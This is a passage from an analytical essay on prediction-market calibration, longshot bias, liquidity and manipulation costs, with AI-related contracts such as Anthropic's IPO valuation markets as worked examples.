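| Each contract equally | −20.7% | −35.7 to −5.6% | +0.82% |
| All money pooled | −18.9% | −42.3 to +4.5% | +0.85% |

The two estimates for Tech agree closely, unlike those for finance, where longshots lost 2.6% by one method and 72% by the other. This is the most relevant evidence that longshots are overpriced in AI contracts, but it is limited. Tech accounted for only 1.1% of the money in the sample. The average Tech event had about four contracts, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't give a Tech estimate that weights parent events equally. That weighting reversed the sign of the result for the whole site. About a tenth of the money in Tech was in contracts that had not resolved by the end of March 2026, which would include any questions about AI in the 2030s.

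Many AI contracts also concern a single company, such as whether a laboratory will release a model by a certain date. Bartlett and O'Hara compared Kalshi contracts about a single company or person with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or share indices. They averaged the Yes price over the first 80% of each market's trading, to exclude the period when the answer is nearly known. In the 6,386 company and personal markets with enough trades, the average Yes price was 4.5 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved to Yes. In the broad markets, the gap was 0.2 points.

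Yes was too expensive at every price level in the company and personal markets. Contracts priced in the forties, for example, resolved to Yes only 37% of the time. This differs from the favourite–longshot bias, under which likely outcomes are underpriced. Under either pattern, a 3% chance of a surprise product launch is probably too high. But a launch priced at 85% would be too low under the favourite–longshot bias and too high if traders simply like to bet that things will happen. Traders who accepted offers in these markets bought Yes 60% of the time, although only 31% of the markets resolved to Yes.

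### How the bias changes as settlement nears

Weather contracts are useful for studying timing because they resolve every day. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 markets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each market had about 7 to 11 temperature ranges. The study uses prices measured at intervals from 48 hours to one hour before the day's temperature peak.

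Contracts priced at up to 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive two days before the temperature peak. The error shrank as the peak approached and became a slight underpricing three to nine hours before it. Contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were badly mispriced in the last 12 hours, and were about ten points too expensive six hours before the peak. In the hours before the peak, favourites were therefore overpriced and longshots slightly underpriced, the reverse of the usual bias. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders first spread their attention over many unlikely temperatures and then become overconfident in the one that remains, but they didn't test this.

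They also calculated what a trader would have made by betting against both kinds of contract in July 2026, using rules they had fixed on earlier data. Of 11,924 bets against longshots 30 to 48 hours ahead, 97.8% won, but the bets lost 0.13% overall before fees because the few losses outweighed the many small gains. Bets against favourites in the last 12 hours won only 21% of the time but returned 51% after fees. That return is based on just 184 bets, has a confidence interval of about 2 to 103%, and ignores the bid–ask spread.

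The timing differs in other markets. On Kalshi, low-priced contracts bought by accepting an offer lost money at each point that Bürgi and colleagues examined in the contracts' last ten days. Page and Clemen found that Intrade prices were biased more towards 50% when expiry was further away. A contract on whether an AI model will top a leaderboard on Friday may behave like a weather contract, since the evidence improves daily and soon settles the question. Traders in a contract on a catastrophe by 2040 get no comparable evidence.

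### Why buyers might overpay

People may simply misjudge small chances. If they do, the error should appear wherever events are unlikely, and patient buyers should suffer from it as well as impatient ones. Bürgi and colleagues built this into a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree, and each chooses between accepting an offer and posting one. The average belief lies a fraction *β* of the way from the true probability to 50%:

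$$\text{average belief} = \text{truth} + \beta\,(0.5 - \text{truth})$$

The model fits the Kalshi returns well when *β* is 0.09, which means the average trader sees a 2% chance as 6.3%. When Bürgi and colleagues set *β* to zero, removing misjudgement but keeping the disagreement, people who posted offers in the model made money, and made the most on cheap contracts. On Kalshi, people who posted offers lost the most on cheap contracts, so the researchers conclude that disagreement without misjudgement can't explain the data.

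That conclusion depends on how the model represents disagreement. It assumes that traders' beliefs have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, whatever their average. For an event with a true chance of 2%, more than a quarter of the model's traders would put the chance below zero. Bürgi and colleagues argue that such beliefs matter little to their results, because these traders act like anyone else with an extreme view. Still, the model is least realistic at the low prices where AI catastrophe contracts trade.

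Misjudgement explains Polymarket's record less well. If people generally exaggerate small chances, sports bettors should do so too, and the errors in points should not be smallest at the lowest prices, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they were. Sports bettors do get quick and frequent feedback, which may teach them to judge chances better, while AI forecasters get much less of it.

People with a taste for long odds would lose money even if they judged the chances correctly, as with lottery tickets. The same people should then keep buying longshots, and they do. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts that had bought the most longshots relative to their other habits. Those accounts made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases. But they lost 22% on them, compared with 20% for everyone else, so they didn't bear an unusual share of the losses.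 Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count this against the idea that a distinct group of gamblers sustains the bias.

The test is weaker than it looks, because gamblers could push up the price for everybody, and two people who pay 3 cents for the same contract get the same return whatever their motives. Some longshot buyers also don't act like lottery players, and evidently buy at 3 cents because they hope to sell at 5. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe matched longshot purchases to later sales by the same account, the completed pairs had earned 9%.

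Disagreement could matter more for AI risk than for most subjects. The traders most willing to buy a cheap contract are those with the highest estimates, and a few of them can hold its price well above what most traders believe, even if nobody is gambling for fun. Under this explanation, the traders with the highest estimates would differ from market to market, and losses would be spread across all kinds of buyer. Accounts at every level of experience did lose money on longshots, with losses ranging from 22% among the most experienced to 44% in the second least experienced group. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider the explanation consistent with their results but had no data on traders' beliefs to test it with.

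All three explanations are incomplete without a reason why other traders don't bet against the overpriced contracts until the bias disappears. One possible reason is that doing so ties up money. Selling one Yes share on each of three candidates in an election normally takes $3 of collateral. In some events Polymarket lets traders share collateral across the answers, so $1 is enough, because exactly one candidate can win. If collateral were the obstacle, longshot buyers should lose less in those events. They lost more, 7.8% compared with 5.9% when contracts are counted equally, and 26% compared with 10% when the money is pooled. But the events and traders were different, so the comparison doesn't rule out collateral as an obstacle, and it provides little evidence about the effect of losing interest over many years.

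Risk is a more convincing obstacle. On Kalshi, people who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated the results of only selling Yes, to every willing buyer, in the company and personal markets. This earned twice as much per market as trading on both sides, but the results varied more than three times as widely. The fifth of markets where this strategy did worst all resolved to Yes, and in many of them some buyers presumably knew what was coming. An AI laboratory's staff often know whether a release is planned for next week, so an outsider who sells Yes on every unlikely release will sell the most shares in the ones that happen. Inside knowledge deters sellers less when the market is about a catastrophe that nobody is planning.

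### What follows for an AI contract at 3%

If the percentage loss is the same at every price within a group, each average implies a different probability for an outcome priced at 3%.

| Average applied to a price of 3% | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, straight-line fit | 1.4% |
| Polymarket below 5 cents, all money pooled | 2.5% |
| Polymarket below 5 cents, each contract equally | 3.0% |
| Polymarket below 5 cents, each parent event equally | 3.2% |
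| Polymarket Tech below 10 cents, each contract equally | 2.4% |

Most of these figures are below 3%, and the one closest to the subject is 2.4%. It is reasonable to suspect that a short-dated AI contract at 3% is somewhat overpriced, but the evidence doesn't support dismissing the price as meaningless or dividing it by ten. For a contract with years to run, the interest lost on money tied up in it could cause a much larger error than any in the table.

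Applying a row's average to a particular contract would be a mistake, because the average can combine overpriced and underpriced contracts. Suppose 100 AI contracts are priced at 3%, and 60 have a true chance of 0.5% while 40 have a true chance of 5.25%. Their average true chance is 2.4%, as in the Tech row. Lowering every price to 2.4% improves the forecast for the 60 but worsens it for the 40. The expected Brier score over all 100 improves by only 0.000036, because both groups get the same correction.

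Qiu and Qiu encountered this problem with real prices when they fitted a flexible correction curve to weather-market prices from December to May and applied it to July. The scores improved so little that the gain could easily have been due to chance.

A correction estimated from one subject can move prices in the wrong direction in another. In Le's Kalshi data, contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. Le also estimates that roughly half of the measured variation between subjects, time horizons and trade sizes is noise, so separate corrections for each kind of contract would also be unreliable. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* cites earlier studies of baseball and ice hockey betting in which favourites, not longshots, were overpriced. The bias also changes over time, and the slope of Bürgi and colleagues' straight line fell from 0.048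 for 2024 to 0.021 for the first months of 2025.

A correction estimated from Tech contracts is also hard to apply to catastrophe contracts. It comes from questions that resolved within a few years at most, and resolved contracts can't show how often human extinction happens when it is priced at 3%. The price of an extinction contract also depends on whether winners could spend their money, which isn't a problem for a bet on a product launch.

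The averages are more useful for a large batch of similar contracts. If 200 short-dated Tech contracts on unrelated events all trade at 3%, their prices imply six payouts, while the Tech average implies about five. Chance would often move the actual number by two or more, so even 200 contracts would be too few to tell which figure was right.

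## Whether low-volume markets are less accurate

On Polymarket, contracts with little trading have scored worse than busy ones. Polymarket's accuracy page compares prices with outcomes at five points, from one month to four hours before resolution, and sorts the Brier scores by volume. In early 2026 the scores were roughly these:

| Volume | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 0.09 |
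| $10,000 to $25,000 | 0.08 |
| $25,000 to $100,000 | 0.07 |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 0.05 |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | 0.04 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 0.03 |
| Over $1 million | 0.02 |

Figures from smaller markets suggest a weaker relationship between volume and accuracy. Manifold's *Calibration* page reports that calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders, and that the site has not yet analysed the effect of liquidity. It also quotes a 2007 paper on small markets, which concluded that 16 traders should be enough for good predictions and that even smaller markets might be as useful, though they may price favourites too low. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found accurate forecasts in markets with as few as 20 to 60 participants.

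These results are compatible. Manifold's finding is about calibration, while the Brier score also measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. But the Brier score depends heavily on which questions people ask, and those questions differ between busy and quiet markets.

### How a lower Brier score can go with less skill

Suppose an exchange has 100 high-volume contracts on candidates with almost no chance of winning and 100 low-volume contracts on whether AI laboratories will meet announced release dates.

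| | Busy contracts | Quiet contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | All at 3% | 50 at 20%, 50 at 80% |
| Events that happen | 2 | 10 of the first 50, 40 of the second |
| Brier score | 0.0197 | 0.16 |
| Score from always forecasting the base rate | 0.0196 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill score | −0.005 | 0.36 |

The busy contracts' Brier score is one-eighth that of the quiet contracts, but their prices were slightly less accurate than simply forecasting the base rate. Traders in the quiet contracts distinguished likely releases from unlikely ones and estimated the odds accurately.

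Difficulty makes a similar difference on real exchanges. Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored Kalshi's prices in the last month of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The average score, where higher is worse, was 0.041 across all 56 state and district contracts but 0.182 in the seven battleground states. The gap reflects how close the battleground races were rather than any drop in the traders' skill, since most of the other states were never in doubt.

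A fixed scale for Brier scores is therefore of little use. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes the analyst Alex McCullough, whose data Polymarket has used, calling any score below 0.1 great. By that standard, the high-volume contracts in the table have great scores and the low-volume ones have poor scores.

Polymarket's overall Brier score was 0.0627 in August 2026, and 26.2% of its contracts had resolved to Yes. Forecasting 26.2% for every contract would have scored 0.193, so the site's skill score was about 0.68. Skill scores for each volume band can't be calculated from Polymarket's published figures, because it gives the share of Yes resolutions only for the site as a whole.

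Even a skill score can overstate a market's skill when it mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are 1% longshots, half are coin tosses, and the market prices them at 1% and 50%. The market has no skill within either half, but its skill score is 0.32 when measured against the 25.5% base rate for the whole set. The score would be inflated in the same way for a volume band full of longshots and close contests.

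Subject matter also varies with volume. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reports that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's trading volume. Comparing the highest-volume band with the lowest therefore partly means comparing these subjects with others.

The published scores also don't always cover the same contracts at each point in time. In McCullough's data, contracts with a volume above $1 million scored 0.0256 twelve hours before resolution and 0.0159 a day before. Forecasts of the same events should improve as resolution approaches, so the two scores probably cover different contracts. For example, a contract that opens 15 hours before it resolves has a twelve-hour price but no one-day price. Similarly, Polymarket's page in February 2026 showed that the leading outcome was right 91.9% of the time a month ahead but only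 88.2% a day ahead.

### Why final volume is a poor guide

These comparisons sort contracts by their final trading volume, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Suppose 100 contracts on AI accidents all trade at 5% with low volume, and five of the accidents happen. The news draws many traders to those five contracts, which end with over $1 million in volume each, while the other 95 end below $10,000.

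The 5% price was right for every market before the news. But if a researcher groups the markets by final volume and scores those early prices, the high-volume group gets a Brier score of 0.9025, because all five events happened, and the low-volume group gets 0.0025, because none of the 95 did. Since lower scores are better, high volume would appear to make forecasts less accurate. A reader raised this kind of objection to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis that had filtered markets by their final number of traders.

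Using prices from just before resolution can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Once a television network has called an election, traders may buy the winner at 99 cents to earn the last cent. Their trades add volume after the outcome is known, and a price taken four hours before official resolution gets an almost perfect score. Other settled questions attract no money because the last cent isn't worth the trouble.

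Accuracy can also cause low volume. If a contract stands at 4% and everyone who examines it agrees with that price, nobody expects to profit from trading. The contract will then look the same as one that stands at 4% because nobody has examined it.

A fair test would measure liquidity and price at the same time. It would also either compare markets on similar questions or use variation in liquidity that is unrelated to the question.

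### Tetlock's test on TradeSports

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, came closest to such a test. A program recorded TradeSports order books about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock kept only contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or a stock index's daily close, and measured liquidity by spread, depth and the volume traded so far.

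Contracts with more liquidity were no better calibrated. The favourite–longshot bias was about as large in liquid contracts as in illiquid ones, and among sports contracts it was significantly larger in those with high volume. For financial contracts, the results depended on how liquidity was measured. Those with the greatest depth had almost no bias, but in those with the narrowest spreads, the returns on favourites and longshots differed by 5 or 6 points.

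Tetlock then asked whether liquidity made prices more informative, meaning further from 50%. Simply comparing liquid and illiquid markets could mislead, because people withdraw their offers when they expect news, so a thin order book may precede a more informative price without causing it. Tetlock therefore used changes in liquidity caused by unrelated events. For instance, financial contracts became less liquid when sports trading was busy, perhaps because some of their traders were watching the game.

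When those traders were distracted, financial prices moved further from 50%. Tetlock estimated that a contract priced at 75 with a two-point spread would have been priced at about 83 with a four-point spread. Greater liquidity made prices less informative in all six versions of the test, and the effect was statistically significant in four. The method assumes that liquid and illiquid prices are equally well calibrated. If they aren't, a price of 83 might just be too high.

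One explanation is that people leave offers standing when news arrives. Suppose buyers have posted $20,000 of bids at 40 cents on an AI model's release by June, and the laboratory announces a delay. Traders who read the announcement must fill all those bids before the price can fall. If the bids came to only $200, the price would fall almost at once. On TradeSports, people who posted offers lost slightly more than 1% on average when others accepted them during bursts of trading in a live event. Before events began, people who posted offers gained about 1%, because they were trading with people who had no news. Depth thus slowed the price's response to news but also protected it from uninformed trades.

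Tetlock dropped observations with a volume or depth below $100 or a spread above ten points, because such contracts had no well-established price to test. The study therefore doesn't show that an almost empty market is as accurate as a busy one. The study's one-day contracts also tied up money only briefly, and their outcomes soon showed which traders were bad. A contract on AI in 2035 would tie up money for years and take as long to expose bad traders.

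### The 2024 election on four exchanges

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang analysed more than 2,500 political contracts on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt had the tightest limits of the three, allowing each trader only $850 per contract.

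The ranking partly reflects what each exchange listed. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many contracts on niche events, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a speech would include a certain word, and those were the least accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that after Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

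The share of contracts that beat chance is a crude measure, since a price of 51% on an event that happens counts as much as a price of 99%. Jack Such, a Kalshi spokesman, argued in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that calibration is the right measure and that Kalshi is almost perfect by it. But calibration doesn't show whether prices distinguish one contract from another. Clinton replied that accuracy was never the paper's main point. The same presidential contract had different prices on different exchanges, and the daily price changes were largely unrelated.

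Heavy trading did not keep prices consistent in the 2024 presidential election markets. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump contracts failed to add up to $1. The national presidential contracts were relatively accurate but less efficient than the niche ones, because their prices often jumped one day and fell back the next. Traders with plenty of money had apparently been reacting to each other. A one-day jump in a heavily traded AI contract may likewise reflect traders reacting to each other rather than to news.

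### The same question in different markets

Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the same event to avoid differences in question difficulty. In the national presidential race, Polymarket, Kalshi, the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt scored 0.219, and three poll-based forecasting models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

This evidence for markets that let in more money concerns a single outcome. PredictIt's average price for a Trump victory was 53% and Polymarket's was 59.5%. Constant forecasts at those levels would have scored about 0.221 and 0.164, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. Had Harris won, they would have scored 0.281 and 0.354, and PredictIt would have done better. In the few other races that PredictIt covered, it nearly matched Kalshi, with 0.193 against 0.182 in two battleground states and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate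 races. PredictIt's $850 cap also doesn't necessarily make a market thin, because thousands of traders can each bet a little.

The thinnest contracts in Crane and Strumpf's data were inaccurate. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives, which drew $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each. They scored 0.241, barely better than a forecast of 50% for every race. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the same races and did better in 20 of the 24. Trading on the model's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar before fees.

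Here the comparison with the model controls for question difficulty, so thin trading is a plausible cause. But Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to tell a thin-market effect from a bad week. House races also tend to swing together, so 24 contracts provide far fewer than 24 independent tests. Kalshi's contract on which party would control the House drew $424,000, more than all the district contracts combined, yet it was also less accurate than the model.

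Larger trades don't guarantee better prices either. Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%, and more so in trades of more than 100 contracts (a calibration slope of 1.74) than in trades of a single contract (1.19). With no other bias, a 20% price would correspond to an actual chance of about 8% in the large trades and 16% in the single-contract trades. The difference was not reliable on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim that large trades cause the error.

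The kind of traders in a market may matter as much as their number. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, reports worse Brier scores in markets with more "toxic" trading, meaning trades that tend to go against whoever posted the offer, often because the other side is better informed. This could be because fear of insiders drives away useful traders, or because people with inside information prefer questions that outsiders find hard to answer.

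*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets using LMSR, an automated market maker, were more accurate than markets using an order book, especially on questions with little activity. A lone visitor can always trade with an automated market maker, but may find nobody to trade with on an order book. Low volume may therefore reduce accuracy more on Kalshi and Polymarket, which use order books, than in an LMSR market with the same number of traders.

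Small play-money markets can apparently be about as accurate as large ones. Hypermind (2026), a play-money exchange, reported that its Brier score and calibration were about the same as Polymarket's and Kalshi's when it applied the same method to all three. This is the company's own assessment, and the questions may have differed between the exchanges.

### What a sparse order book can reveal

Hassoun points out that the open offers on a thinly traded contract are a skewed sample of what traders believe, which limits their use to a researcher who distrusts the contract's price. Suppose the highest bid on an AI contract is 22 cents and the lowest ask is 48 cents. Several people may think the chance is about 35%, but they see little to gain from posting an offer, and an offer near the middle is the most likely to be matched and disappear. The offers that remain come mainly from people with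 more extreme views.

Hassoun tries to infer traders' beliefs from the visible offers. He assumes a general shape for the distribution of beliefs and a rule for how likely each belief is to show up as an offer. He then simulates order books and searches for beliefs that would produce both the offers and the price on the real exchange. Hassoun applied this method to Polymarket's contract on a basketball game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics in May 2025. Wider bid-ask spreads led to more dispersed estimates of belief, and order books with more offers on one side led to lopsided estimates.

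The answer depends on the rule assumed for inferring beliefs from orders, because a gap in orders between 22 and 48 cents is consistent with 50 people who agree on 35% or with nobody at all. Researchers can compare the beliefs they infer during a basketball game with the changing score, but they have no such ongoing check for an AI contract that runs for years.

Markets with an automated market maker may have no offers to examine, so Hassoun uses the price history alone to estimate how strongly the price responds to trading. In the example markets, the estimates fluctuated around a stable average, so several weeks of price history could help identify markets where small trades can move the price a lot.

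### Accuracy and the cost of moving a price

A market can be accurate on average and still be cheap to distort on the day somebody quotes it. *Building the truth machine* (2026) describes a dashboard by Hall and Paschal that estimates how much a trader would have to spend to move the price of each political contract on Kalshi and Polymarket by five cents. They call a contract "reportable" if that is expensive and "fragile" if it is cheap, and they advise news outlets not to report fragile prices. Only 1.3% of political contracts were reportable.

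The typical bid–ask spread was more than 20% of the midpoint price. For a contract near 50 cents, that is a gap of over ten cents, which leaves the probability very uncertain. For a contract at 5 cents, it is just over one cent, and one cent is the narrowest spread possible where prices move in whole cents. The percentage therefore overstates how thin the market is for unlikely events, including most catastrophes.

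Moving a price and keeping it there also cost different amounts. Hall and Paschal note that some traders have programs ready to respond with offers that don't appear in the order book. A price that looks easy to move may recover within minutes if such programs are running, but could otherwise stay wrong for weeks. Checking the price on another exchange would help, but only 18% of 1,826 active US election questions were on both Kalshi and Polymarket. The overlap is probably even smaller for contracts on less standard subjects.

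Like the random pushes on Manifold, such distortions would barely change average accuracy scores. If manipulators moved one in every hundred well-calibrated prices by 20 points, the average Brier score would worsen by only 0.0004, too little to notice against Polymarket's overall score of 0.0627.

One person may still influence a price that is expensive to move. In autumn 2024, a single trader used several accounts to build a position on a Trump victory on Polymarket, reported at more than $30 million. Trump's price there averaged 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap the trader caused. Any increase the trader did cause improved Polymarket's Brier score, because Trump won.

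## What AI markets have done in practice

Moving the price of most AI contracts costs far less than $30 million. In March 2026, a Polymarket contract on Anthropic reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion was priced at about 90%. Scott Alexander had cited the contract on his blog earlier that month. Lowering the price to 75% would have cost $59 counting the offers on one side of the order book, or $370 counting both sides. Almost nobody traded between 9 and 15 March in a Manifold market that he cited in the same post.

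In February, traders could also bet on whether the US government would ban Claude by 31 March. A $1,000 trade would have moved the Polymarket price by about 20 points. On Kalshi, the best bid and ask were about 40 cents apart, so the last traded price could jump by more than 20 points whenever a sale followed a purchase, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Traders earn little by correcting distorted prices in thin markets. On Ventuals, a small trading platform, a future on Anthropic's share value fell from $530 to $480 and returned to $530 over four days around the start of March. Trading volume was about $600,000, but one person could have caused the whole movement by selling $40,000 worth and later buying it back. A trader who realised at once that the fall was unjustified might have made about $1,900.

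News sites repeat such percentages without describing the market behind them. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) argued that the figure "carries weight because it reflects actual dollars at risk". It also repeated a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. It did not give the volume, spread or number of traders for either contract, or define a burst bubble or a pause.

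Some AI contracts do attract real money. An Asterisk article reported about $25 million of trading on which laboratory would have the best model on a given date, but described these contracts as too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Its author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets. Still, Kalshi's weekly version uses the ranking on Arena, a site where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, so a price could predict next week's vote perfectly without helping someone who wants to know which model is more capable or more dangerous.

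### Anthropic's stock market debut, answer by answer

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO). Polymarket traders had been betting since August on what the company would be worth at the end of its first day of trading. The table gives early November prices from the Polymarket market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* The bids are calculated from the prices of No shares.

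| Answer | Volume | Bid for Yes | Ask for Yes | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | $12,323 | 0.6¢ | 2.4¢ | 1.5% |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | $19,467 | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6.5% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | $67,976 | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 65.5% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | $127,216 | 15.0¢ | 21.0¢ | 18.0% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | $52,326 | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7.2% |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | $17,232 | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.5% |
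| $2.50 trillion or more | $12,378 | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.3% |
| No IPO by the end of 2027 | $10,447 | 0.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 1.6% |

The midpoints add up to about 101%, which looks consistent, but traders had no risk-free way to profit from errors of a few points. Buying one Yes share of every answer would have cost $1.14 for a certain payout of $1, and selling one of each would have brought in only 88 cents.

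Higher volume did not reliably mean a narrower spread. The $2.00–2.25 trillion answer had the third-highest volume but the widest spread, so its probability could have been anything from 3 to 11%. The answer with the most volume was no longer the favourite. Even the leading answer had three different percentages on the same web page. The midpoint was 65.5%, the price of buying Yes was 68%, and a written summary gave 62.8%, which was close to the bid.

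Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, reported that the price of the $1.25–1.50 trillion answer rose from 8% a month before the shares began trading to 39.85% the day before and 61.95% on the morning trading began. Over the same month, the implied chance of a value above $1.5 trillion fell from 89.6% to 28%.

Duprey attributes much of the gap to the share count specified in Polymarket's rules. Polymarket multiplied the closing share price by the basic share count, which covers only shares that already exist. A diluted count adds shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the basic count and $1.5 trillion on the diluted count.

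The shares closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On the basic share count, that made Anthropic worth about $1.29 trillion, in line with the headline of Cirrone and Chu's *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (2026). The answer that had stood at 6.5% in early November therefore won under Polymarket's rule. If the shares had closed about 3% lower, the winner would have been "under $1.25 trillion", which had stood at 1.5%.

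The early-November midpoints have a Brier score of 0.168 across the eight answers. Giving every answer an equal 12.5%, which requires no information, would have scored 0.109 (lower is better). One outcome proves little about the traders' skill, but in this case their confidence made the forecast worse than an equal split.

It is harder to tell whether the traders were slow. Anthropic originally planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78. Even at $78, the shares would have had to rise about 45% on the first day for the company to be worth more than $1.5 trillion on the basic share count. A prediction-market price near 90% was therefore hard to justify once that range was public. Before then, traders also had to guess the offer price. The fall from 90% to 28% probably reflects both new information and traders reading the rules late.

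Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* shows how much the share count could matter. It tracks a future on Anthropic's market value, and that future stood at $1.739 trillion the day before the shares began trading. If the future uses the diluted count, it implied a share price of about $96, very close to the actual $97.17. A trader who took the $1.739 trillion at face value and bought Polymarket's $1.50–1.75 trillion answer would have lost, even though the implied share price was nearly right.

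Polymarket also had contracts on when Anthropic's shares would begin trading. In early November, its *Anthropic IPO by __?* market had a total volume of $6.48 million. Slightly more than half of that was on deadlines that had already resolved, and half of the remainder was on the 31 December deadline. The contract for the actual date, 19 November, had a volume of $15,474 and stood at 23%.

The bids on neighbouring deadlines were inconsistent. Someone was offering 38 cents for a contract on an IPO by 20 November, but the best bid for the 23 November contract was 35 cents, even though the later contract pays whenever the earlier one does. No one could exploit this, because the lowest ask for 23 November was 62 cents. The site displayed 49% for that date.

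### Resolved AI markets on Manifold

Detecting an average bias in AI market prices requires data from many contracts. In August 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compared prices with outcomes for Manifold's resolved yes/no markets. It used prices from three days after each market opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved.

Early prices clustered near 50% and were about 8 percentage points too high on average. About 36% of the markets resolved to Yes, so the average early price was roughly 44%. This average overestimate fell to about 6 points at the halfway mark and 1 point near the end. The table gives Brier skill scores for several topics, which can overlap. The column for a constant 50% shows the score each topic would have had if every price had stayed at the usual default.

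| Topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Constant 50% | After three days | Halfway | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | −0.12 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | −0.15 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | −0.07 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | −0.36 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| New Year's resolutions for 2024 | 6,082 | 16.3% | −0.83 | −0.277 | 0.144 | 0.746 |

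Three days after opening, AI markets were only modestly better than a forecaster who gave every question the 31.8% base rate. AI safety markets had even less skill, but their raw Brier score was better (about 0.164 compared with 0.181) because fewer of their events happened.

The early scores are still much better than those of a constant 50% forecast. If most of these markets opened at 50%, traders corrected much of the error from that default within three days. A question about whether a laboratory will release a model by June is easier to answer in June, so the later improvement in scores doesn't mean that early prices were slow to adjust.

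A pull toward the 50% starting price can't explain the whole 8-point error. It would make prices below 50% too high and prices above 50% too low, but early prices were too high across the whole range. The default may have contributed to the error below 50%, but something else must have caused the error above 50%.

One likely cause is that some topics rarely resolve Yes. People rarely keep New Year's resolutions, yet early prices in the 6,082 markets on them scored the same as a constant price of about 36% would have, which is more than twice the actual rate of Yes outcomes. Traders may have been generous to their friends or enjoyed betting on Yes. There were so many of these markets that they probably account for a good part of the average error. The analysis gives no separate figure for how much too high AI prices were, so readers can't correct an AI contract's price by subtracting the 8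 points.

How the author selected markets may also have created part of the error. The analysis dropped markets that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders by the end, about a third of the total. A market often resolves as soon as its event happens but otherwise stays open until the deadline, so dropping short markets removes events that happened early. Suppose 100 markets stand at 40% on their third day, and 40 of the events happen, ten of them before the end of the first week. The price was right, but dropping those ten markets leaves 30 events in 90 markets, or 33%, so the price looks almost seven points too high.

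This is a look-ahead bias, since nobody could have known on the third day which markets would last a week. After a reader pointed it out, the author agreed and tried to redo the analysis, but this was difficult because Manifold replaces the planned closing date with the actual one when a market resolves early. The author then announced that the post would return to draft. The table therefore comes from a version its author no longer endorsed, although the broad increase in skill over a market's life would probably remain after a correction.

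Leaving out unresolved markets causes a bias in the other direction. A question on whether AI will do something by 2040 can have resolved by now only if the event has already happened or someone has ruled it out. A researcher who looked only at resolved long-term questions might therefore conclude that traders underestimate AI.

In markets that ran for about a year, the early price predicted outcomes barely better than the base rate. In some groups of markets with many months to run and little trading, it did worse than the base rate. These markets are the most similar to a new question on AI risk, but the analysis grouped markets by their final volume, which nobody knew at the start.

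### Contracts on an Olympiad gold medal

Sudden news is a better test of whether prices are slow to adjust. A slow market's price should drift towards the outcome for hours or days afterwards, though it may never get there if the news doesn't satisfy the contract's wording. Traders with inside information move the price before the public hears the news.

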